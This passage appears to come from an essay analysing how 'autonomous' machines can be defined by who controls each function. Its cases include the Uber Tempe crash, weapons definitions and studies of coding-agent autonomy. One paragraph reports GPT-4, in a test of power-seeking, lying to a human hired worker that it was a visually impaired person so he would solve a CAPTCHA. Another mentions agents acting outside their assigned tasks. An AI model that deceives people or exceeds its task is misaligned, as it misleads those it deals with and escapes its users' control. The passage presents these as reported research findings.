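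The meta-analysis found a stronger effect in six experiments where the more automated design selected actions as well as analysing information. In these experiments, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. This suggests that people who may have to take over should keep some part in choosing what to do. But the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure.

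An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) supports the same conclusion. It compared manual control with two degrees of automation in a pilot's task. Under partial automation, the computer found and identified the target, but the pilot decided whether to release the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation, and the paper recommends leaving the final release to the pilot.

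But faster responses don't show that the pilots judged the targets well. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation that, like Wood, said someone who reflexively approves recommended strikes is exercising little judgment.

### The dissent from nuclear control rooms

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis may predict what happens in simple work, but object that only four of the 18 experiments used people other than students, and that these four show little sign of the trade-off. In one, with military personnel working outside their own speciality, routine performance was worse with more automation. Two found no effect on routine performance, and one, with airline pilots, found a clear benefit. Only one of the four, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect.

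Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) then ran their own test, reported in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*. Licensed crews in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant carried out realistic procedures with computer support, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. The crews' awareness of the situation rose with more automation, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or performance after a failure.

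Wickens and colleagues reply that the simulated fault was in the plant, where a valve didn't close, and not in the automated procedure system, which kept working. A system that helps crews deal with faults may well help more when it does more, provided it doesn't break down itself. They also object that the test of awareness measured whether crew members knew which readings were important, instead of whether they knew what the readings were. A crew member could know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. The crews' own ratings of how far they had lost touch with the process did fit the lumberjack effect.

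These are good reasons to doubt that the experiment refutes the effect, but they don't show that the effect occurs among trained crews. Experiments with students who had a few hours' practice can't show that either. Wickens and colleagues themselves call it an open issue. The meta-analysis gives a designer good reason to test what happens when the automation fails, but not a way to predict how much worse a particular crew will do.

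Drivers are a simpler case than nuclear crews, but the findings about them also conflict. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) is a meta-analysis of studies on cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. It reports that some earlier studies found that partial automation left drivers with an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often.

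### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the fullest account. It comes from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents but doesn't assign legal blame.

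On routes Uber had mapped in advance, its software did all the driving, including changing lanes, turning and stopping at traffic lights. Uber required the operator in the driver's seat to monitor the road and the software, take over in an emergency, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. She could take control at once by braking, steering or accelerating.

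| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | 45 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | 44 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | 43 | Recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
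| 0.2 | 41 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | 39 | Disengages | Starts to steer |

Each time the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross. It also could not assign the goal of crossing the road to a pedestrian who was not at a crossing. The operators' training, by contrast, included motorised dummies that moved out in front of the car.

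In the last 1.2 seconds before the crash, the software followed a rule that Uber had chosen. If avoiding a crash required very hard braking, the software held back the brakes for one second, without sounding an alert, to allow time for it to check for a false alarm or for the operator to take over. If the allowed braking could no longer prevent the crash after that second, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to soften the impact. The car was about 73 feet from the woman when the pause began, close to the shortest distance in which it could have stopped, and about 12 feet away when the alert sounded.

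An attentive operator wouldn't have needed the alert. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, 243 feet away, with nothing blocking the view and enough street lighting to see by. The NTSB calculated that braking fully within 1.9 seconds of that point would have stopped the car in time. This seems slightly cautious, because it appears to subtract the time needed to stop from the time left before impact, although a braking car covers less ground than one at a steady speed. The car needed a little over 70 feet to stop, so the operator could have waited about 2.6 seconds:

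(243 − 73) feet ÷ 66 feet per second ≈ 2.6 seconds.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show, and she had spent 34% of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it. Nineteen minutes before the crash, she had taken 3 seconds to respond to an audible warning that the software was disengaging. She might have responded faster in an obvious emergency, but the alert before the crash came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to use.

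Uber had also set the Volvo's own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies feared that the two sets of radar would interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver hadn't responded, the car would have missed her in 17 versions and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

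About five months before the crash, Uber had stopped putting a second operator in each car because the tablet made reporting simpler and the company wanted to run more cars. The remaining operator had to do the reporting as well as watch the road, with nobody beside her to notice a hazard or phone use. A camera faced the operator, but supervisors rarely checked the video. The checks they did make over about ten months caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the crash.

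The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety practices among the contributing factors. It also called her distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to monitor a machine badly when it rarely fails. Complacency doesn't fully explain her choice to watch a television show against company policy. But she had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times, so looking away may have felt safe. The 18 other cases suggest that Uber should have expected such distraction.

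### Adding conditions to a power

A control table for the test car would list the operator under "Monitor" and "Stop". Both entries would accurately record what Uber told her to do, but they would overstate how well the pedestrian was protected. An obvious fix is to count someone as having a power only if they have the information, time and skill to use it.

The time condition can be made fairly exact. Let *W* be the time between the first sign of danger that a person can perceive and the last moment at which acting would still prevent the harm. The person can use the power only if

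*W* ≥ time to notice + time to decide + time to act.

In Tempe, *W* was about 2.6 seconds for an operator watching the road as the car left the bend. An operator relying on the alert had no time to stop the car, because the last moment for stopping had passed by the time it came. The entry under "Stop" should therefore read "operator, if watching the road; otherwise nobody". Information and time should be considered together, because an earlier warning gives the same person more time.

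But the operator arguably met all three conditions. She could have seen the woman, she had over two seconds, and the NTSB ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. She wasn't paying attention. A person who ignores a brake pedal in a lapse that nobody could have expected still has the power to press it, just as a lifeguard reading a novel can still swim. But if a job requires more attention than people can usually give, its designer can't rely on the operator to give it.

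Attention should therefore be a fourth condition, with a time limit. Uber let operators work for up to 4.5 hours before a compulsory break, nine times the half hour that Bainbridge gives as the limit for watching a quiet display. The comparison isn't exact, because more happens on a city street, but most of it needs no response from the operator while the software is driving well.

The changes that Uber made before it resumed testing in December 2018 affected all four conditions.

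| Condition | At the time of the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Information | No alert during the one-second pause; Volvo's warning off | No pause; Volvo's warning on |
| Time | Top speed of 45 mph | Top speed of 25 mph |
| Skill | At least three weeks' training | A new course of at least three weeks, with yearly recertification |
| Attention | One operator; a break after at most 4.5 hours; video rarely checked | Two operators; a break after 2 hours; a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds |

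The lower speed may have done the most to give the operator time to act. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so a car that needs about 74 feet to stop from 45 mph needs about 23 feet from 25 mph. Uber also turned Volvo's automatic braking back on and let its own software brake hard even when that could only make a crash less severe. Those two changes make the pedestrian's safety depend less on the operator's ability to stop the car, but they don't improve that ability.

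Operators meet the conditions only with some probability, so test results would be more useful than a yes-or-no entry. One such result is the share of operators who brake within two seconds after an hour of uneventful driving. Testers would have to surprise people with failures, since operators who expect one will watch more closely. They would also have to repeat the tests whenever someone changes another row, because, as Dekker and Woods argue, reassigning one function can change the work involved in the others. When Uber removed the second operator, the person in the driver's seat kept all her formal powers but had a harder job. Skill also fades, so a result from an operator's first week may not hold a year later. To maintain skill, Bainbridge suggests having operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift or practice on a simulator.

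No amount of training will be enough for failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning. Bainbridge says the response to these failures must be automatic and reliable, whatever the expense. If that isn't possible and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, she says the process should not be built. A control table for such a process should have "nobody" in the operator's cell under "Stop", even if the operator has a stop button.

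## Learning machines and general-purpose agents

Filling in a control table requires a list of the machine's functions. Making this list is laborious but possible for a test car or a reconnaissance aircraft. It is harder for a machine that learns, because its rules may change. It is harder still for an AI agent with a broad goal, such as finding out why a shop's sales fell, because the agent works out the steps itself.

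### The line between automated and autonomous

Williams holds that an autonomous function differs from an automated one because it adapts, whereas McFarland sees only a difference of degree. Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, illustrate the usual distinction with a toaster. A toaster that heats every slice for the same time is automated, and one that senses when the toast is done is autonomous. They also mention a clothes dryer that adjusts its heat with a moisture sensor unless its owner sets a fixed heat. If adaptation marks the line, the dryer is autonomous on the sensor setting and automated on the fixed one. This makes it hard to sort machines into two classes, but a description of a machine's functions can include the setting among the conditions under which each one operates.

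Autonomy could also be defined by when a machine's course of action becomes fixed. A program that prints the seven times table takes the same steps on every run, so its programmer could write them all down beforehand. Nobody can write down a robot vacuum cleaner's route beforehand, because it depends on where the chairs are. By this definition, a machine can be autonomous without learning.

This test is clearer than asking whether a machine adapts, but even a thermostat passes it, since nobody knows in January exactly when it will switch the boiler on in March. If a program stops to ask its user what to do next, its course is settled while it runs, but by the user. Adding the condition "without a person's intervention" excludes this case and more or less restores the functional definition. The test is a matter of degree too, since a washing machine can follow a fixed programme but weigh the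 load to decide how much water to use. The scale has a definite lower end, where nothing the machine does depends on its surroundings.

Goodrich and colleagues propose a measure instead of a line. A robot's "behaviour potential" is the set of all the courses of events that its program can produce within a time limit, from every possible starting point. Its "success potential" is the part of that set that reaches the goal. They then define

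fulfilment = size of success potential ÷ size of behaviour potential.

Their example is a thermostat that has 20 minutes to cool a room. If the air conditioner is strong enough, the thermostat succeeds from any starting temperature in the range, so its fulfilment is 1. They conclude that the thermostat is autonomous in the sense that it needs no human input, but not in the sense that it can do many interesting things. A general-purpose agent may instead have an enormous range of behaviour, much of which fails. People who call a machine "adaptive" are often praising its range of behaviour, which is a poor guide to how much help it needs.

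### Whether a weapons definition should mention learning

*A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) compares 12 definitions from governments and international organisations. Only the French and Chinese definitions emphasise learning. Taddeo and Blanchard regard the US and Red Cross definitions as the most comprehensive, but criticise both for leaving out learning.

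Their main reason is that learning makes a weapon harder to predict. They cite the French government's argument that a lethal autonomous weapon would probably have to learn, because nobody can program it in advance for every situation in a city battle, and that people could then not foresee what it would do. This unpredictability makes it harder to control the weapon and to hold anyone responsible for it. It also makes it harder to carry out the legal review of new weapons that Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires of states. Reviewers have to foresee a weapon's effects, but a weapon that keeps learning after the review is no longer the one they tested.

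Taddeo and Blanchard's own definition of an autonomous weapon uses two technical terms. A machine's internal state is its configuration at a given moment, and its transition rules determine how that state changes. When a robot vacuum cleaner adds a chair to its map, its internal state changes. If it also changed how it makes maps after bumping into a glass door, it would change its transition rules, which is what Taddeo and Blanchard mean by adapting. An autonomous weapon must at least be able to change its internal state to pursue a goal in changing surroundings, without another agent's direct intervention. It "may also" be able to change its transition rules.

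This definition sharply separates autonomous machines from simpler ones. A land mine is merely automatic, because it reacts to a footstep and pursues no goal. Automated machines adjust to feedback, and autonomous ones also change their own internal states, whether they follow written rules or learn. But the definition may include simple machines it was meant to exclude. The thermostat in Goodrich and colleagues has no memory, so it has no internal state of this kind to change. If an engineer adds a timer that keeps the air conditioner from switching on twice within five minutes, the thermostat gains such a state and seems to qualify as autonomous.

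The words "may also" are a bigger problem because they make adaptation optional in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition, so it can't affect which weapons the definition covers. A gun that follows fixed rules and a drone that learns in flight both qualify. This is sensible, because a government could avoid a definition that required learning by switching the learning off. Adding the same clause to the US definition would probably not change which weapons it covers either. Taddeo and Blanchard's concern about learning would be better addressed in the rules for reviewing weapons, which could require a new review whenever the rules a weapon follows change.

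Taddeo and Blanchard are more convincing when they separate autonomy from control. The French definition treats a lethal autonomous weapon as one with no link to the chain of command. They reply that human control remains possible even when automation makes human intervention unnecessary, so governments can decide how much control they want however capable the weapons become.

### Rules that nobody wrote

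McFarland argues that learned rules still express the operator's intent, because people wrote the higher-level rules that produced them. A small simulation by Goodrich and colleagues is a useful test of this claim. A robot starts in the bottom left corner of a 17-by-17 grid, and its goal is the top right corner. It gains 2 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for moving into a wall. A computer uses these points to calculate the best move from every square, so nobody writes the robot's route.

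In the harder version, the robot goes in the direction it has selected only 40% of the time. The best moves then keep it close to where it started, because the way to the goal leads through narrow passages where it would probably hit a wall. The calculation also reduces the value of a reward by 10% for each move of delay. The goal is at least 32 moves away, so at the start the 2 points are worth at most

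2 × 0.9³¹ ≈ 0.08,

while a collision on the next move costs a whole point. In an easier version the robot goes the right way 90% of the time and the reduction is only 0.1% per move. The reward then keeps nearly all its value, and the robot is far more successful.

Goodrich and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate low and high fulfilment. But a programmer who wanted the robot to cross the grid might have chosen the first set by mistake. The robot would then have stayed in its corner, even though its rules followed exactly from what the programmer entered. McFarland can correctly reply that the programmer controlled the outcome by choosing the points, and that control may be enough to make the programmer answerable for an outcome they did not intend.

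The grid has only 289 squares, so the programmer could print the best move for each one and notice the problem. Nobody can do this with a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Calderonio discusses an experiment in which the Alignment Research Center, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, gave GPT-4 the goal of gaining power and becoming hard to shut down. GPT-4 had to get past a puzzle that websites use to keep out software, and the researchers suggested that it hire a person to solve it. When the person asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 said it was a human with impaired vision. The lie served the goal the researchers had set. They had prompted GPT-4 to reason about its reply, but nobody had told it to lie or written a rule that called for it.

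Trained behaviour can also be what its developers wanted. The AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic adds that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The developers intended Claude to ask questions, but nobody decided which ones a particular user would get.

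McFarland's claim therefore holds reasonably well for behaviour that developers intended and then tested for. Other learned behaviour reflects only what the developers allowed. Even where the claim holds, the intent is mostly the developers', since the operator may have typed only one sentence and may know nothing about the training.

Many models also stop learning before their release. Their rules, which no one wrote by hand, no longer change, so these models aren't adaptive in Taddeo and Blanchard's sense, though they may surprise their operators just as much as adaptive ones. Testers can at least examine the same model that people will use, whereas they have to keep retesting a model that continues to learn.

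### One agent in five roles

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is roughly how much an agent can affect its surroundings, goal complexity is how complicated its goals can be, and generality is how wide a range of tasks it can handle. Separating these dimensions helps explain why agents are hard to describe by function. The difficulty comes mainly from generality and complex goals, and it would remain even if a person approved an agent's every action. A driverless taxi needs little guidance, but engineers can list what it does because it has one kind of job.

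In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang argue that autonomy is also separate from capability, because developers can require even a very capable agent to consult its user before each action. They imagine an agent asked to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. Without changing the agent's model or tools, its developers can give the user any of five roles.

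| User's role | Who plans the work | What the user can do | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | User | Direct the whole job and call on the agent for help | The user reads reports, and the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries |
| Collaborator | Both | Edit the plan and the results, or take over at any time | The agent reads reports while the user analyses data |
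| Consultant | Agent, with the user's advice | Pause the agent, comment and request changes | The agent asks which topics to explore further |
| Approver | Agent | Approve or refuse certain actions and supply passwords | The agent asks for a login and proposes a format for the report |
| Observer | Agent | Read the activity log or switch everything off | The agent delivers a finished report |

These roles are more informative than a level number because they specify what the user can still do. An approver, for example, can choose before the work starts which actions will need approval. But, as with Sheridan's levels, the five roles form a ladder on which the user has less control as the agent depends less on the user. At the top, the agent works without the user's involvement, and the user can only switch it off. Developers could also build an agent that works without help but lets its user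 edit the plan or take over at any time.

The same problem affects the test that Feng and colleagues propose. Testers first run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it doesn't succeed often enough, they let a user approve actions, then give advice, and so on until it does. The agent's level depends on the least user involvement it needed to succeed, so the test measures how much help the agent needs. An agent that offered its user full collaboration but could complete the tasks alone would get the highest level, even though its developers had designed it for a lower one. The test would give the intended level only if the agent refused to continue without its user.

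Other organisations have already adopted the roles. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to decide how strictly a company should govern its agents, but it describes the observer as able only to monitor, leaving out the off switch an observer would want in an emergency.

### What people hand over to a coding agent

Anthropic's study of autonomy in use combined two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. One was a set of whole Claude Code sessions. The other was a random sample of 998,481 "tool calls", single actions such as running a program or sending a message, made by agents that customers had built on Anthropic's models. Claude classified the data because privacy rules kept the researchers from reading it themselves.

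One measure was turn length, the time Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes about three months earlier, but later became somewhat shorter. Time is a weak measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. One of its models has a mode that produces output 2.5 times faster, which might shorten a 45-minute turn to as little as 18 minutes without changing how much the user delegated.

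Claude Code normally asks its user to approve each action, but users can switch this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched it off in about 20% of their sessions, and people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. A control table would show these experienced users giving up "Approve" and relying on "Monitor" and "Stop", while a single scale would probably show only that Claude had become more autonomous.

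Anthropic takes the extra interruptions as a sign that experienced users are actively watching, which may be true, but the evidence is limited. These users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. About 32% of interruptions supplied missing information or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An interruption in 9% of turns also doesn't show whether anyone was watching during the rest.

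Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of these stops) and less often to get approval (11%). As tasks became more complex, these stops increased faster than interruptions by users. Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. A control table for such an agent therefore needs a row for deciding when to consult the user. If the agent makes that decision, a user who seems to control the difficult choices may never hear about some of them.

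Customers' agents seem fairly closely supervised. About 80% of their actions came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to involve a human in some way, though the true share is probably lower because Claude sometimes reported a human where there was none. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. Human involvement was less common on highly complex tasks, where it might seem most useful, than on the simplest ones (67% of actions compared with 87%).

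Anthropic scored groups of similar actions separately for autonomy and risk, each from 1 to 10. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. Someone who supervised only the most autonomous agents would therefore monitor the system checks and miss the riskier chemical handling.

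### Who writes the code at Google DeepMind

Programming at Google DeepMind shows why it helps to name the function being automated. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) ("Google announces self-improving AI. The company's own report sees no acceleration"), AI writes more than 75% of the laboratory's production code. But in September 2026 people fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to agents, up from 7.5% in April. The other 88% or so still needed a person to steer or contribute.

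| Function | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Writing production code | AI, for more than 75% of it |
| Carrying a code change through | An agent alone for 11.9% of changes, otherwise with a person |
| Reviewing changes before release | People |
| Choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems | Mainly people |

These figures describe different functions, so they don't conflict. Even the fully delegated changes remain under some human control, because a person checks them before release. The 11.9% figure doesn't account for the size of each change, so a one-line fix counts as much as a major redesign.

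Google gave a similar figure for the whole company in April 2026, when it said that AI generated 75% of its new code. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, has since called that number "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that Google's programmers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. This is another reason to ask who makes which decisions. We can still identify who approved a function after a programmer and an agent have rewritten it five times between them, even if there may be no good answer to who wrote it.

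The figures also do not show how much the agents contribute to progress. Mathur (2026), in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads Google DeepMind, attributes the recent jump in its models' abilities to AI that helps improve AI. According to Mathur, he also says that Google will keep human oversight of the process. An agent could greatly speed up the work while a person still directed most of the changes.

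### Choosing the next subtask

The idea that users set the goal and delegate the steps is older than today's agents. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) summarises a 1998 scheme by Michael Lewis that divides a person's use of a computer into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, planning an action, carrying it out, perceiving the result, interpreting it and comparing it with the goal. Lewis's "semi-autonomous" agent does everything except set the goal and form the intention. For example, it might compare prices across many shops once its user has said what to look for. His "adaptive" agent also forms the intention, using its user's past actions to predict what they will want next.

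Choosing the next subtask fits the definition of a function because project managers have long done it for other people, and it can be described separately from doing the subtask. Researchers can also measure who does it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used Claude to read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, list the meaningful decisions in each, and attribute each decision to the user or to Claude. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and which approach to take, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. Each instruction led to about 10 actions on average, and to about 16 when Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions.

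This function can therefore go on the list, but including it changes how the rest of the list can be used. For example, a householder might ask an agent to get the flat ready for six dinner guests on Saturday. The agent can run the robot vacuum cleaner, order food and send emails.

| Function | Set goals and limits | Choose | Approve | Perform | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the next subtask | Householder | Agent | Nobody | Agent | Householder |
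| Vacuuming | Householder | Agent | Nobody | Robot | Householder |
| Ordering food | Householder | Agent | Householder, above £100 | Agent | Householder, until the shop sends it |
| Sending emails | Householder | Agent | Nobody | Agent | Nobody, once sent |

The function in the first row determines how often, in what order and for what purpose the agent uses the other three. If the agent takes ten actions, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible sequences, even before counting what the emails might contain. The agent might email a guest to ask about allergies. It might also email the guest's employer with the same question, although nobody listed "contacting employers" as a function because nobody thought of it.

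A list can't cover every subtask that such an agent might invent, but the householder can limit what it may do. The agent might be allowed to write only to the six guests, spend no more than £100 and cancel nothing without asking. The table must then describe permissions more than expected behaviour, and the entry for "Sending emails" is too coarse unless it specifies the recipients. Permission to run code is even coarser, because it covers almost anything a computer can do. Limits also need enforcement, because AI agents have sometimes acted outside the tasks people gave them. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon explained* reports that Google monitors its Gemini 4 Argon model at work so that it can stop a task that goes beyond what the user intended.

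An agent can choose its own subtasks while still serving a goal set by its operator. For example, an agent asked to arrange a dinner may decide to buy candles without being told to, which can make it look as though it governs itself. But it buys the candles for the dinner, so it should drop them if the householder cancels. If it kept buying them, it would be a slightly better candidate for having a goal of its own, though the householder would more likely conclude that it was malfunctioning.

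The contrast is less clear when the goal is vague. An agent told to "buy six candles" has almost nothing to decide, but one told to "make Saturday a success" has to decide what success would be. This happens in ordinary work. Anthropic counted deciding what counts as done as a planning decision, and Claude made about 30% of planning decisions overall. A user who hands over that decision still sets the goal in name, but the agent determines much of its content. A control table can show this with a separate row for "deciding what counts as done".

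Calderonio instead locates the difference in the fact that somebody has to start a machine. A machine can't object to being started, whereas a complex organism can receive an input and decline to act on it. But chatbots regularly refuse requests, and Claude Code stops to ask questions when it could have continued. Calderonio could reply that training produced these refusals, so they are no more the machine's own than its obedience is. That may be right, but then the argument depends on where the machine's dispositions came from, and the start button adds little. A person may also be several steps removed from starting the machine. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another agent, so the householder's agent could start a shopping agent, which could start a third to compare prices.

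In all these cases, people still set the final goal and can change or withdraw it. The table could also list "revising the final goal" as a function, with "householder" under "Choose". If an agent one day belonged in that cell, the entry would show that the agent could change its goal, but not whether it did so for its own reasons or because its training had made the change likely.

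## Whether the definition removes the ambiguity

Whether the functional definition removes the ambiguity of "autonomous" depends on what removing it means. The definition does well at making clear what a careful speaker means by the word, but there is little sign that it has changed how people in general use it. It also can't settle whether a machine is able to govern itself, because choosing what to call machines doesn't show what they can do.

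### Clarity

A stipulated definition sets what a word means in one discussion, whatever it means elsewhere. Physicists define "work" as force multiplied by distance, so someone who holds a heavy suitcase still for an hour does no work on it, however tired they get. "Autonomous system" is likewise a term of art in engineering, as Porter's thesis puts it, so engineers can reasonably give it a technical meaning.

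The functional definition is clear once a speaker specifies the machine, the person it is autonomous from, the function and the conditions. Suppose someone says that a robot vacuum cleaner is autonomous from the householder in choosing a route through a tidy flat. Two people can check this by watching the machine and the householder for a week, even if they disagree about Kant's account of autonomy.

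In his own chapter, Williams holds that machines cannot be autonomous, and then defines autonomous functioning in machines. These positions are consistent if he means self-government in the first case and unattended operation in the second, as he presumably does. But readers have to notice the change of meaning for themselves, which the definition was supposed to spare them. Williams also lists "self-direction" among the behaviours that autonomous functioning may include, so his definition of the newer sense contains a word from the older one. The four-place version avoids this because "intervening" is the only word in it that needs explaining.

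In *Normgiving Technology?*, Gransche finds a similar problem in definitions that call a system autonomous if it can decide between options. When people decide, they prefer one outcome to another. Gransche argues that machines have no preferences, so these definitions explain one borrowed word with another. An extreme case is a 2002 paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory on how to measure the autonomy of drones. It distinguished automatic systems, which do exactly as programmed, from autonomous ones, which have "free will", though its author may only have meant that a drone could choose between courses of action.

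Unclear definitions also make research hard to interpret. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, mention one study in which people trusted a robot more when it was more autonomous and another in which they trusted it less. Both results could be right, because the first study seems to have measured autonomy by how little people intervened and the second by the robot's cognitive abilities.

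Kim and colleagues distinguish six forms of robot autonomy, and the functional definition can record most of them.

| Form | What varies | How a functional description could record it |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | The four-place relation, with the operator as the party |
| Shared | How far the operator and the robot are both purposefully involved | Separate functions, or two names in one cell of a control table |
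| Non-deterministic | How little of the robot's behaviour people specified beforehand | Partly, by listing the goals and limits that people set |
| Cognitive | How far the robot plans, learns or reasons, including about right and wrong | Planning and similar activities as functions |
| Physical | How far the robot acts physically, for example by leaving a pen or recharging itself | Moving and recharging as functions |
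| Intentional | How far the robot pursues a goal that it represents internally | No place for it |

A robot that roams at random with nobody steering it has full operational autonomy but no intentional autonomy. The four-place relation doesn't capture this difference, because a machine can perform a function unaided whether or not anything inside it represents a goal. The difference can matter to an operator, since a low fence will probably contain the random robot, but a robot that represents a goal on the other side may look for a way around. A description of the second robot should therefore mention its goal in a note, much as a description of a machine that learns should mention the learning.

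### How people use the word

Kim and colleagues also examined how researchers use "autonomy" in 500 papers from two conferences and two journals on human–robot interaction, all with "autonomy" or a related word in the title, abstract or keywords. Only 98 papers defined the word explicitly, and another 137 implied a definition. Another 238 used it just as a label, as in "autonomous robot". The other 27 used it only when summarising earlier research or discussing human autonomy.

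In 178 (76%) of the 235 papers with a stated or implied definition, "autonomy" meant operational autonomy, which is close to the functional sense. Specialists who explain the word therefore mostly agree on roughly what it means. But fewer than one paper in five explained it outright, and Kim and colleagues could only assume that when the word was used as a label, it had the operational meaning, if any. Operational autonomy also usually describes a whole robot, without naming the function.

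These researchers wrote for one another, and other writers are probably less careful. Bächle (2023), in *The age of machine autonomy*, observes that "autonomous" is often used for anything related to AI, although it also points to a real and growing independence from human control. More than a decade after Williams's chapter, Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* (2026) still lists "autonomous" among the words that make writing about AI imprecise and misleading.

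Physicists have been more successful with "work" because they can enforce their meaning. A student who uses the everyday meaning in an exam gets the wrong answer, but nobody checks how a robot maker's brochure uses "autonomy". Regulators and courts can insist on a definition in the documents they control, and a company can do so in its contracts. Elsewhere, readers will give the word its usual meaning.

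People's impressions of a robot's autonomy also depend on things unrelated to the definition. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, people judged a robot more autonomous and more intelligent when it looked more human. They also did so when it came with a story about the robot instead of just an instruction manual, even though a story doesn't reduce how much help a robot needs.

### Giving up the word

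If people won't keep to a definition, it may be better to stop calling machines autonomous. Helen Smith, Kerstin Eder and Jonathan Ives argue this in a paper summarised in *Hasta la vista baby*, a post by their research project, the TAS Functionality Node. They don't count the robot from the *Terminator* films as autonomous because, although it adapts and makes decisions, another agent set its overall goals and limits. They also argue that calling a system autonomous treats it as a moral agent that could answer for bad decisions, when responsibility belongs to the people who design, develop and operate it.

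The argument about goals won't persuade an engineer, because it assumes that "autonomy" must mean self-government. The argument about responsibility is better, because it depends only on how readers are likely to understand the word. But new vocabulary may not help much. SAE avoids "autonomous", yet some carmakers adapted its numbered levels to advertise "L2.9" driving. The word is also hard to avoid entirely. The "TAS" in the name of the critics' project stands for "trustworthy autonomous systems".

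Stensson and Jansson (2014), whom Gransche cites, would go further and stop describing technical systems with words coined for humans. That would presumably rule out "learning" and "decision-making" as well. Other writers keep such words but put them in quotation marks or add "quasi-". Gransche thinks neither remedy is promising because the words are already in use everywhere.

In *Artificial Agency and the Game of Semantic Extension*, Fossa explains why people borrow these words. Engineers build artificial agents to carry out functions that only living things used to carry out, so words for living things are the natural starting point. It would be hard even to imagine a self-driving car without referring to human driving. Fossa thinks an entirely new vocabulary would be too awkward to replace ordinary language, and that people can only choose how carefully they borrow words.

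Tollon suggests a more modest restriction. He accepts saying that a machine causes something or acts for someone, but has reservations about calling it an autonomous agent. The phrase "acting for" is useful in practice because it leads people to ask whom the machine is acting for.

### Keeping the word but dividing it

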